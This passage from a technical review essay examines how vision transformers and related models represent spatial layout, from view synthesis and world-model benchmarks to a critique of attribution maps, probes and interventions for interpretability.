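and a gain of 3 decibels means about half the squared error. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling View Synthesis Transformers*, and Szymanowicz, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LagerNVS*, both report scores on RealEstate10K, a set of mostly indoor video clips, with two input photographs.

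| System | What it uses to draw a new view | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| GS-LRM | Coloured blobs with coordinates | 28.10 |
| LVSM | The input photographs, processed again for every view | 29.67 |
| SVSM, from Kim and colleagues | Learned tokens | 30.01 |
| LagerNVS | Learned tokens from a network first trained on 3D reconstruction | 31.39 |

SVSM's squared error is about 36 per cent lower than GS-LRM's. On a more varied set of scenes with four input photographs, LagerNVS scored 27.56, compared with 22.30 for DepthSplat, which predicts blobs.

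Szymanowicz and colleagues point out that blobs should be able to represent the thin parts and reflections that the competing systems got wrong, so these results don't show that blobs are a poor way to store a scene. The hard part is training a network to predict the right blobs from a few photographs. Two of the competitors, AnySplat and Flare, also force every blob to lie on the line of sight of a pixel in an input photograph, which leaves holes wherever no photograph shows the surface. LagerNVS can fill in a simple floor, but it blurs more complicated hidden regions because it averages over the possibilities. A version that generates one plausible possibility gives sharper results, but they may still be wrong.

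Explicit systems also remain competitive on large scenes. *LVT* (2025) predicts blobs for a whole scene in one pass and reports better new views than earlier methods. Views of an explicit scene also agree with each other because they all come from the same blobs, an advantage that PSNR doesn't directly measure. SVSM draws each view separately from shared tokens, so only its training makes the views agree.

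The implicit systems still depend on geometry. When Kim and colleagues gave SVSM more than two photographs, extra training soon stopped helping. They fixed this by building the cameras' relative positions into attention, much as rotary encoding builds in the offsets between patches. SVSM also keeps a token for every patch of every input photograph. When they compressed the scene into a fixed number of tokens, the system improved much more slowly with extra computing power.

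The first transformer in LagerNVS started as VGGT, which had learned geometry from photographs with known depths and camera positions. In a smaller comparison, starting from VGGT gave a score of 21.0, compared with 18.0 for training from scratch and 18.2 for starting from DINOv2. A network can therefore benefit from learning explicit 3D structure even if it never outputs that structure. The benefit may shrink with more data. According to *Scaling Transformer-Based Novel View Synthesis Models with Token Disentanglement and Synthetic Data* (2025), all the existing 3D scene datasets together contained fewer than 100,000 scenes.

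### When the camera comes back

*Video world models* generate video while a user steers the camera. They are a harder test because the user can turn away from the cup, walk into another room and come back. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) notes that a model can predict the next few frames well and still fail to retain information about an object it showed earlier.

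*WorldProbe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models. A second AI system steered the camera, choosing each movement after seeing what the model had just generated. Runs could last up to 180 seconds, but no model passed one minute in more than 27 per cent of its runs. The researchers estimated the camera's path from the generated video and picked out frames at least eight seconds apart that showed nearly the same view. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text, then rated how well those frames matched on a scale from 0 to 10.

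| Model | Same scene | Same layout | Same objects | Same texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlayaWorld (best overall) | 7.28 | 6.12 | 6.01 | 6.71 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 7.14 | 5.75 | 5.81 | 6.54 |
| DreamX-World | 6.92 | 5.07 | 5.07 | 6.47 |
| LingBot-World (worst overall) | 4.59 | 3.22 | 2.92 | 4.37 |

When the camera returned to a place after a short absence, the models often kept the rough layout but lost fine detail. After a longer absence, or when the camera returned from a new direction, they sometimes replaced the place with a different scene. Wang and colleagues emphasize the loss of texture in the milder cases, but all ten models scored lower for layout than for texture. The lower layout scores may partly reflect how the rating model uses the scale.

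During an average run, Matrix-Game 3.0's image quality rose slightly, but its score for sensible objects and geometry fell by 0.051 points per second, or about three points per minute.

Other benchmarks found similar problems. *WorldMemBench* (2026) tested nine models and found that their memory of a place got worse with repeated visits. It also found that a model that kept a static scene stable didn't necessarily track events that changed it. *MBench* (2026) tested 12 models on more than 1,040 cases and concluded that the models have trouble maintaining a lasting state of the world.

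These benchmarks don't show whether the missing map causes the low scores, because the models also differ in size, training and memory. AlayaWorld and Matrix-Game 3.0 keep or retrieve earlier observations, which may explain their higher scores, but so does LingBot-World, which scored worst. Some video models outside this group store explicit 3D structure to preserve places between visits. A fair test would be to train two versions of one model, identical except that one stores a point map, and compare what they show when the camera returns to a place.

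### Pictures stored without a grid

Image generators often work on a compressed version of a picture. An *image tokeniser* produces this version by converting the picture into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a decoder can rebuild the picture from those tokens. According to *MixTok* (2026), tokenisers usually keep a grid in which each token corresponds to a place in the picture. A *one-dimensional* tokeniser instead produces a short list of tokens that don't correspond to particular places.

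TiTok, for example, can represent a whole picture as a list of 32 tokens. *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training* (2025) describes how TiTok combines the picture's patches with a few extra tokens, lets them exchange information through attention, and keeps only the extra ones. The list may have an order, but the order isn't spatial. *One-D-Piece* (2025), which builds on TiTok, trains its list so that a program can drop tokens from the end and still rebuild the picture from the rest, whereas a grid has no natural end to drop them from.

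These lists can preserve pictures well. The tokeniser in *Semantic One-Dimensional Tokenizer for Image Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) rebuilt pictures more accurately than the grid tokenisers it was compared with at the same 0.07 bits per pixel, or about 4,600 bits for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. One of the measures was PSNR, which compares pictures pixel by pixel, so the list must preserve where things are as well as what they are. But the tokeniser's training also encourages its tokens to represent meaningful content, so dropping the grid may not fully explain its accuracy.

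The grid comes back when the decoder rebuilds the picture. In *DetailFlow* (2025), the decoder starts with a grid of identical blank tokens, adds a signal for each one's row and column, and fills them in using the list. TiTok's decoder also predicts a grid of tokens before it produces any pixels. This arrangement resembles Lehar's videotape and player. But the decoder needs a grid because it has to produce a picture, and a system that only had to report whether the cup was left of the lamp might not need to rebuild one. *MixTok* uses both formats, with a list for the whole picture and a few grid tokens for local detail.

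### Giving a language model a map

Vision-language models can answer spatial questions in words without drawing anything. Researchers have tried to improve these answers by giving the models a map of the scene or asking them to make one, with mixed results.

*ViSRA* (2026) tested models on part of VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos, and gave them a correct map of each scene along with the video. The map made little difference on most types of question. In one example, the model answered correctly from the video alone but incorrectly when it also had the map. Models with extra training on spatial tasks did well on VSI-Bench but no better than ordinary models on a different test.

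*Answer Self-Consistency with Margin-Triggered Question Re-Arbitration for the CVPR 2026 VidLLMs Challenge* (2026) reports that telling a model to build an internal map before answering didn't consistently improve its answers about left and right, depth or height. The videos contained abrupt cuts and changes of viewpoint, which are hard to combine into one simple map.

*Map2Thought* (2026) gives more encouraging examples, in which Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5-Thinking got a direction or a distance right only with a map that included measurements. But these few examples don't show how often such a map helps.

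The clearest success comes from *Active Exploring like a Pigeon* (Deng, Zhang and Qi, 2026), which trained a model to use a map of objects' positions and orientations that it updated as it received new views. The model also wrote short pieces of code stating spatial relations, such as which object is to the left of another. A program checked these against the map, so the model could get credit for correct intermediate steps. It answered 80.5 per cent of the questions correctly on MindCube, another test of spatial reasoning. On the rotation questions it beat the best previous method by 29.5 points, or 53.2 per cent in relative terms, which implies a rise from about 55 to 85 per cent. The code checks and the training could account for much of this gain, so it doesn't show how much the map contributed.

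A map adds little if the model can't use it, and errors in the map can mislead a model that does. *AlloSpatial* (2026) lets a model request a map with coordinates from a separate tool. Its instructions warn the model that objects may be missing, duplicated or in the wrong place, and tell it to check the map against the video.

### The same cup at two positions

A system that combines several views of a room has to match patches that show the same object in different pictures. Positional encoding can get in the way because it describes where a patch is in its own picture, not where the object is in the room.

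Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026) studied this in 14 vision transformers in *Geometry without Position?*. They cut two overlapping crops from one picture, so that the same pixels appeared at different positions, and measured the similarity of matching tokens, where 1 means they point in the same direction. For DINOv3, which uses rotary encoding, similarity fell from 0.93 to 0.66 as the shift grew from one position to three. Similarity rose to 0.96 when they gave matching patches the same position in both crops, without retraining the model.

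They conclude that mismatched positions cause the loss. This fits the DINOv3 results, but DINOv2's similarity recovered only from 0.53 to 0.58 at the largest shift, and SigLIP2's fell from 0.69 to 0.62. The crops also differ outside their overlap, and attention mixes that content into every token, so position can't explain the whole difference.

In a second experiment, the networks matched patches between the left and right pictures of 370 stereo pairs. The pictures were 448 pixels wide, and the table gives the average error in pixels.

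| Positional signal | DINO (absolute encoding) | DINOv3 (rotary encoding) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| Removed | 24.2 | 51.9 |
| Shuffled the same way in both pictures | 8.4 | 60.4 |
| Shuffled differently in each picture | 63.9 | 60.5 |

Scrambled positions worked well with absolute encoding as long as both pictures shared the same scrambling, but they failed with rotary encoding, presumably because shuffling destroys the offsets that attention relies on. Positional labels can therefore work as arbitrary names for matching, without preserving the layout.

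However, most objects in these pairs shifted by less than the width of a patch, so the correct match usually had the same positional label in both pictures. A network could find the match from the label without working out depth. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how tokens carry labels than about how networks represent three-dimensional space.

### No layout, or a learned one?

Networks that succeed without a built-in 3D layout might not need one, or they might learn one during training. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for learned 3D structure in video generators trained only on 2D video. They used small networks to read 3D properties from the generators' activity. The best generators did very well, sometimes better than large models trained specifically for 3D tasks. Their activity therefore contains information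 about depth and shape, but this alone doesn't show that the generators use it.

Bratulić and colleagues went further by disabling parts of DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3. They focused on a rule that connects any two photographs of a scene. A point in the first photograph fixes a line of sight, so the matching point in the second must lie somewhere on a particular line. If **x**₁ and **x**₂ are the two points, written as column, row and 1, the rule is

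**x**₂ᵀ **F** **x**₁ = 0

where **F**, the *fundamental matrix*, is a table of nine numbers that depends on the cameras. For two identical cameras side by side and facing the same way, the equation reduces to row 1 = row 2. If the rim of the cup is in row 120 of one photograph, it must be in row 120 of the other.

None of the three models was trained to produce **F**, but probes could recover it from all of them. The models do learn to predict camera positions and lens settings, which together determine **F**. In VGGT, attention heads began to match corresponding patches around layer 10, and **F** became much easier to recover at layers 13 and 14. Disabling four of the matching heads in one layer badly damaged VGGT's estimates of the camera positions, while disabling heads in randomly chosen early or late layers had little effect. This suggests that VGGT relies on matches between patches,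 which it learned to find.

Shi and colleagues found a related change in VGGT. The tokens for the same pixels in two shifted crops became less alike until about layers 6 to 10, then grew almost identical by the last layer. The researchers suggest that VGGT works out one coordinate system for both crops. That is plausible but unproven, because probes could still recover each patch's row and column in its own crop from the later layers. The tokens may encode both a shared position and a position within each crop.

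VGGT therefore supports the idea that a network can learn a layout, but it learned from depths and camera positions. The video generators had neither, and the world models' failures suggest that such networks may learn mostly local structure. A model can represent the depth of everything in view without keeping a lasting record of the room next door. Wang and colleagues similarly describe current world models as systems that redraw their immediate surroundings without a persistent memory of the whole space.

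Someone who believes that scenes require a layout can always say that a successful network must have learned one. That claim is testable only if they also say what a learned layout would do besides produce good pictures. If SVSM's tokens contain a layout, researchers should be able to find the part that represents the cup's position and change it so that the cup moves to the same new place in every view, appearing in front of or behind the lamp according to its new depth. If they could move the cup only by making a separate change for each view, SVSM would be drawing consistent pictures without a shared layout.

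## What the views imply for interpretability methods

Researchers who wanted to move the cup in SVSM's tokens would first have to find where the tokens represent its position, and where they would look depends on the method. Some methods assume a map, in which activity at a position is about that position in the picture. These include attribution maps (heat maps meant to show which regions drove a network's output), attention maps, and overlays that colour each patch by how active a feature is there.

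Researchers who use other methods assume that the model uses a code. The 768 numbers in a token are the coordinates of a point in *activation space*, and a direction in that space is a fixed way of weighting the numbers. Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to look for content, including location, in directions, and similarity analysis to look for it in the distances between points.

### Four patches

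Suppose a picture has four patches, which show a cup, a blank piece of wall and two pieces of bare table. Each patch's token starts as a single number for the evidence of a cup in that patch, 10 for the cup and 0 for the others. One round of attention mixes the tokens, and the network adds the results to get its score for "cup".

| Token | Weight on cup | Weight on wall | Weight on each table patch | New value |
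|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Wall | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 6 |
| First table patch | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Second table patch | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

The wall's token contributes 6 of the 10 points, so a heat map of the tokens' contributions would give the blank wall 0.6 of the attribution and the cup only 0.3. The wall's pixels contain no evidence of a cup, but its token contains information from the cup's patch, much as high-norm background tokens in real transformers contain information from other patches.

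Researchers can check the heat map by changing either the picture or the tokens. For example, repainting the wall in another plain colour might lower the wall token's weight on the cup from 0.60 to 0.58.

| Change | Score for "cup" |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Repaint the wall | 9.8 |
| Paint over the cup | 0 |
| Set the wall's token to zero after attention | 4 |
| Remove the wall's patch before attention and rescale the other weights | 5.8 |

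The network uses the wall patch's token for storage, so the heat map is correct that the token matters but misleading as evidence that the wall's appearance does. Repainting the wall exposes this error. Setting the token to zero or removing the patch from the input can seem to confirm the map, because both take away the token's stored information.

Real tokens contain many numbers, so the wall's token could also record that the cup is one patch to the left. The cup's location would then be part of that token's content, where a heat map can't display it.

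### How attribution methods assign credit

Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used attribution methods, has four steps.

1. Take the activations of a late layer and arrange them as one grid per feature.
2. For each feature *k*, calculate how much a small increase in its activation would raise the class score, and average this over all positions to get a weight *α*ₖ.
3. At each position, multiply each feature's activation *A*ₖ by its weight and add up the products. The heat is max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ).
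4. Stretch the grid over the picture.

The hottest cell lies over the evidence if the network keeps information at the place it came from. If attention has moved the information, the hottest cell lies at the new location, which in the example is the wall. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies attribution methods to a ViT-B by discarding the class token, arranging the other 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid and treating that grid like one from a convolutional network. This assumes that each token still describes its own patch.

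The assumption can fail even in convolutional networks. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) describes a network trained so that it could not use the lower part of the picture, yet the heat maps gave that part positive scores. This can happen because Grad-CAM applies each feature's average weight everywhere, including places where the activation has no effect on the network's output.

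Attention maps have a different weakness. A map of one layer shows how strongly tokens draw on one another, but *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* points out that it doesn't show whether they exchange position or content. *Attention rollout* multiplies the maps of successive layers to trace attention back to the input patches. With only one layer and all tokens counted equally, it averages each column of weights in the first table, giving the wall 0.30, the cup 0.25 and each table patch 0.225. The wall comes first again, this time because rollout measures how much attention a patch receives but not what information the patch contributes.

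A gradient at the input measures how much the score would rise if a patch contained slightly more evidence of a cup. If we hold the attention weights fixed, the gradient is 1.0 for the cup, 1.2 for the wall and 0.9 for each table patch. This correctly shows that extra evidence would raise the score most at the wall, but it doesn't show which evidence produced the present score. Multiplying each gradient by the evidence in the patch gives 10 for the cup and 0 for everything else.

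*Layer-wise relevance propagation* also gets the example right. It divides the score among the activations in the last layer, then divides each activation's share among the earlier activations that produced it, and continues back to the pixels. In the example, it first splits the 10 points into 3, 6, 0.5 and 0.5, then assigns them all to the cup's patch. The shares in each layer must add up to the score, a requirement called *conservation*. Conservation doesn't guarantee the right location, because the misleading map of the tokens also adds up to 10.

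Conservation of relevance is also hard to maintain in newer transformers, many of which merge patches or limit attention to small windows. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) applied an existing version of relevance propagation to five such networks and found that the total relevance sometimes collapsed to zero or grew several times larger. The maps often looked fine because their hottest point was still on the object. The paper proposes a method that avoids these changes in the total by using one conserving rule for each of four basic operations.

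Another approach is to build the attribution into the network. *SAP-ViT* (Zhang, Nejdl and Tang, 2026) replaces the class token with a weighted sum of the final patch tokens. If patch *i* has weight *αᵢ* and final token *eᵢ*, the patch adds *αᵢ*(*w*·*eᵢ*) to the score of a class with weight vector *w*. The score is exactly the sum of these contributions and a constant. An influential token may carry information from other patches, so Zhang and colleagues trained a second network to estimate which input patches that information came from.

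This addresses the problem in the four-patch example, but the training may work against it, because it rewards the second network when its estimate for a token resembles that token's own input patch. That could shift credit back to the wall. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as approximate. *ConEx* (2026) explains a network's output using visual concepts. For transformers, it avoids the issue by giving only an overall score for each concept, and it describes locating those concepts in the image as an open challenge.

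### What the tests of attribution maps can detect

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some popular attribution maps hardly depended on what the network had learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output, and checked whether its maps changed. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly assigned labels. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back through the network, and a method that combined it with Grad-CAM both failed. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without having learned anything.

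Passing a randomisation test is weaker evidence than failing one. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of pure noise do very well on these tests, because two noise maps have nothing in common. They also argued that an accurate map should keep some of its structure when the higher layers are randomised. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake should stay irrelevant whatever changes in the layers above. When they tested the methods by covering parts of the picture instead, Guided Backpropagation beat several of the methods that had passed the randomisation tests.

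*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising the weights of its network, which keeps patches more separate than usual, changed the resulting maps a lot. This shows that the maps depend on the learned weights. But the misleading heat map in the four-patch example would also pass this test, since random attention weights would no longer gather the evidence in the wall's token.

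Deletion tests detect that error better because they change the picture. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) masked all 196 patches one at a time, first from most to least important and then in reverse. If a map is accurate, the prediction should fall quickly in the first order and slowly in the second. The score is the difference between the areas under the two prediction curves. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, attention rollout scored 0.27, relevance propagation 0.34 and BiCAM, the paper's own method, 0.38. On a two-category task, rollout scored 0.15 and BiCAM 0.46.

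Nishankar and colleagues object that modern transformers often give the same answer when part of the picture is missing. In their tests, a score called Faithfulness Correlation was indistinguishable from noise. This doesn't contradict the results for BiCAM, because masking every patch in order eventually removes all the evidence. But a small change after one deletion can have several explanations. If two patches contained cups and either was enough for the network's answer, deleting one would barely change the output even though the network used both. Masked pictures also look unlike anything in the training data.

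A third kind of test checks whether the heatmap highlights the object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks didn't reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and a closely related method scored best when the target was a box around the object, except on transformers with a simplified form of attention. Scoring against exact outlines showed that most of this advantage came from the box test being too easy. *HiLRP* similarly notes that a fixed blob in the middle of the frame gets a nearly perfect score on pictures with large central objects. It still reports a score of 0.97 for its own method on this kind of test, compared with 0.55 for competing methods.

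Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested 11 networks with between 7 and 303 million parameters on pictures of pets and chest X-rays. In most comparisons, the larger networks' heat maps were no better placed than those of the smaller networks. Some networks classified well even though almost none of the heat fell in the region that experts had marked. Such a network might be relying on something else in the X-ray, or the heat map might be wrong, and this test doesn't show which. In one of the X-ray sets, the marked region also covered an average of only 1.4 per cent of the picture, so heat spread evenly over the whole image would score close to zero too.

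### Probes and their controls

A researcher who uses a probe doesn't have to assume that information has stayed in place. The usual procedure is as follows.

1. Run a trained network on pictures for which some property is known, such as the depth of each patch.
2. Record the tokens without changing the network.
3. Fit a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w*·*h* + *b* predicts the property from a token *h*.
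4. Test the prediction on new pictures.

If the network keeps location in a map, a probe can read what is in a patch from that patch's token. If it codes location, a probe can also read a cup's position from the token of a wall patch. Many studies look only for the first case, because they label each token with a property of its own patch.

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, used probes to find spatial information at every layer of a ViT-B trained only to classify images. One probe predicted whether a patch contained part of an object's boundary. Its score was average precision, which is 1 if the probe ranks every boundary patch above all the others and about 0.34 for a random ranking. Another probe estimated each patch's depth in photographs of rooms.

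| Layer | Boundary score | Boundary score, random weights | Depth error (metres) | Depth error, random weights (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| 12 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.09 |

The random-weight columns come from an untrained copy of the network and show how well a probe can do without anything the network has learned. For example, position alone helps a probe predict depth, because the bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows something close. The trained network's advantage in the middle layers is therefore good evidence that it learned more about boundaries and depth. The depth errors at layers 5 and 8 are the same to four decimal places, which weakens Sanghavi's further conclusion that probe performance peaks first for boundaries and two or three layers later for depth.

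One control is to train the probe on an untrained network. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another in 2019, while studying language models. In their *control tasks*, the probe learns arbitrary labels, such as a random category for each word. If the probe does as well on these as on the real property, it may be succeeding by memorizing.

Researchers could give each of the 196 positions in a vision model a random number and train a probe to predict it. Even a simple probe might succeed, because 768 weights are enough to fit any set of numbers if no position's vector is a weighted sum of the others. This is also why shuffling the positional vectors didn't stop Mannes and colleagues' probe from working. So a probe that predicts the correct column doesn't show that the network codes columns in order. A stricter test would be to train the probe on the odd columns and test it on the even ones.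 It should succeed if the code places column 6 between columns 5 and 7, and fail if each column has an unrelated vector.

A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the information may be there in a form the probe can't read. In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) therefore say that their linear probes measure how accessible information is, not how much there is. They tested how well probes could recover the amounts of coarse and fine detail in 10,000 pictures. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, represents each picture as a list of numbers, which it shortens in a final step. The probes lost some accuracy at that step, but they lost about as much when Kitessa and Zhao shortened the list with random weights instead. Without that comparison, the loss might have looked like a result of CLIP's training.

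### Sparse autoencoders and similarity

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained to approximate a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction in activation space, which the autoencoder multiplies by a strength that is zero for most features. Training reduces the difference between the sum and the original activity while keeping the number of active features small. The researcher then names each feature by looking at the image patches where it is strongest. In 2025, Samuel Stevens and colleagues applied the method to vision transformers.

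A sparse autoencoder treats content as directions in activation space, but researchers naming its features can still assume that each token describes its own patch of the image. For example, the autoencoder might correctly find a strong "cup" feature in the token for a blank patch of wall. A researcher who highlights the patches where the feature is active would see the wall highlighted and might name the feature "wall near a cup". The researcher could check this name by repainting the wall and then the cup to see which one changes the feature's activation.

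Mannes and colleagues' row and column features show that a dictionary can be useful for studying location but incomplete. Their trouble with rotary networks shows that failing to find a location feature is weak evidence that a network has none.

Similarity analysis can show that a code preserves spatial relations, but tokens can be similar for several reasons. A token for a wall might resemble a token for a cup because both contain evidence of the cup. A program that grouped similar tokens into objects would then count the wall as part of the cup.

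Position can cause the opposite mistake by hiding changes in content between layers. Researchers often compare activity in different layers to see how much a network changes its representation. In DINOv2, early and late layers look quite similar. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* found that much of this similarity disappeared after removing the average activity at each position. The positional signal had persisted through the layers while the content changed greatly. Removing these averages made little difference in a network trained with labels.

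### Why decodable does not mean used

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Suppose each token in the four-patch example has a second number for the cup's colour, which the network doesn't use to calculate the score. A probe could still read the colour perfectly. Changing the colour number in every token would leave the score at 10, whereas setting the wall's evidence number to zero would lower it to 4.

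It matters which output they measure. Sanghavi removed the direction that the depth probe reads from each token *h*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*ŵ*)*ŵ*

where *ŵ* is *w* rescaled to length 1. At layer 5, the probe's error rose from 0.88 to 2.29 metres. Removing random directions instead left it almost unchanged. Sanghavi concludes that the network concentrates depth in a single direction, but acknowledges that the test doesn't show the network uses depth to classify pictures.

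Even the first conclusion goes too far. After the removal, *w*·*h*′ is always zero, so the probe predicts the same depth *b* for every patch in every picture. Its new error depends only on how far *b* is from the real depths. A random direction in a space of 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to *w*, so removing one usually changes the probe's prediction very little. The contrast would therefore appear even if many other directions carried depth. To find out whether they do, Sanghavi would have to fit a new probe to the altered tokens. (Removing random directions also had more effect than the 1 per cent limit stated in the paper. The average error rose by 9 per cent at layer 0.)

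In a second experiment, Sanghavi tracked the effect through later layers by taking 20 pairs of pictures with very different depths and copying only the depth component from one picture's tokens into the other's. After a change at layer 8, the next layer's probe detected 76 per cent of the original shift, and the probe four layers later detected 18 per cent. After a change at layer 1, only 12 per cent remained one layer later. Sanghavi interprets this as the network repeatedly recomputing depth. Alternatively, the change might have survived in full but been harder to detect, because each layer has its own probe and the probes may read different directions. Measuring the network's choice of category after each change would show whether it used the depth signal for its task.

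Intervening on a network can also mislead. Setting activity to zero may put the network in a state it never encountered in training, so the damage may overstate how much it normally relies on that activity. Swapping in activity from another picture partly avoids this problem. A small effect doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the information, because other parts may compensate. In Mannes and colleagues' rotary networks, some attention heads mattered much more after the researchers disabled others.

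The best evidence comes from a change with a specific predicted result. If researchers think a direction represents the cup's column, they can change the activation along it by an amount that should shift the cup's represented position three columns to the right. The network should then output that the cup is to the right of the lamp and still recognize both objects. Random changes of the same size should not have that effect. If the change only made the network less accurate, the evidence would be much weaker.

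### Limiting what patches can exchange

Attribution would be simpler if patches exchanged less information. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, trained small vision transformers in which every exchange had a cost. Each of the 36 attention heads had to send its updates through a noisy channel, and training minimized

total error = classification error + *β* × information sent

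The information is in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits, and a larger *β* makes communication more expensive. (Murphy's measure gives an upper limit on the information, not the exact amount.)

Without attention, the network classified 69.2 per cent of pictures correctly on a set of 100 categories, compared with 78.2 per cent for an ordinary version. Allowing about one nat of communication between patches for every ten patches improved accuracy by one or two percentage points, and allowing one nat per patch added about two more. A network can therefore do much of this task by pooling what it finds in separate patches, without working out how they fit together. Tasks that depend on layout, such as saying whether a cup is to the left of a lamp, may need much more communication.

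In the network without attention, a token can contain information only about its own patch and position, so a heat map of the tokens' contributions can't credit a patch with evidence from other patches. The map can still be hard to understand, because the patches in a single picture often favoured more than 50 different categories between them, and the network averaged their predictions.

At *β* = 10, only one attention head remained active. Its strongest updates went to patches that looked like part of a repeated pattern. Murphy tested this by copying a patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places in the picture. With more copies, the head's message moved further in the same direction. All three networks trained at *β* = 10 had a head that seemed to respond to repetition. At *β* = 4, four heads were active. One responded to copies in the same way, and another showed no consistent response. At *β* =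 0.01, all 36 heads were active.

The penalty on messages also gives Murphy some evidence that the network uses them. A probe can find information that has no effect on the output, but here training should silence a head whose messages don't reduce the classification error enough to offset the penalty. This doesn't show what the messages contribute to a particular answer. A heat map of the messages' information, in nats, also needs careful interpretation because it marks the patches that receive information, not the ones that supply it.

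Murphy studied networks trained under this restriction, and an ordinary transformer might never develop a head that has the same function. Murphy also notes that the sparsest networks still differ greatly from those that perform nearly as well as an unrestricted transformer.

### What the methods leave open about experience

Researchers who decode activity from a person's visual cortex can also ask what the person sees. An image classifier can't answer that question, so any conclusion about its experience has to come from a theory.

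Lehar's theory requires a value for every location and working connections between neighbouring locations. Researchers could test a network for both by changing one token and following the effects. A network that stores evidence of the cup in the wall's token doesn't meet his requirements at that location. Meeting them would show only that a network has the structure Lehar thinks experience has. He also expects any experience in a digital computer to be fragmented, which no analysis of tokens could test.

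For Dennett, a theory explains experience once it explains what a system can do and what it judges to be true. Evidence that a network uses its codes is therefore more relevant to his view than to the others. If a system used the label "pink" in all the ways that a person does, he would see no further question about whether the pink was really there for it. The classifiers in these studies use their labels in far fewer ways than a person does. Someone who agrees with Thompson would say that even a complete account of use leaves out the experience. Neither probes nor interventions can settle that dispute.

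Haun and Tononi, like the researchers who edit activations, define causes and effects by the results of interventions. But editing a token tests connections in the program, while IIT applies to the computer's physical parts. Even a complete causal analysis of a vision transformer would therefore not show what IIT implies about the computer running it. Probes would help even less, as the comparison of the seven-unit grid and map illustrates.

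Similarity analysis measures something central to quality-space theories. If a network's later layers respond to the similarities between its states, researchers could work out which of its experiences would be alike, supposing it had any. To decide whether it had any, they would need another part of the theory, such as Rosenthal's requirement that the system be aware of its own state. They could look for such awareness with the same kinds of intervention, but finding it would be evidence of experience only to the extent that they already had reason to believe the theory.
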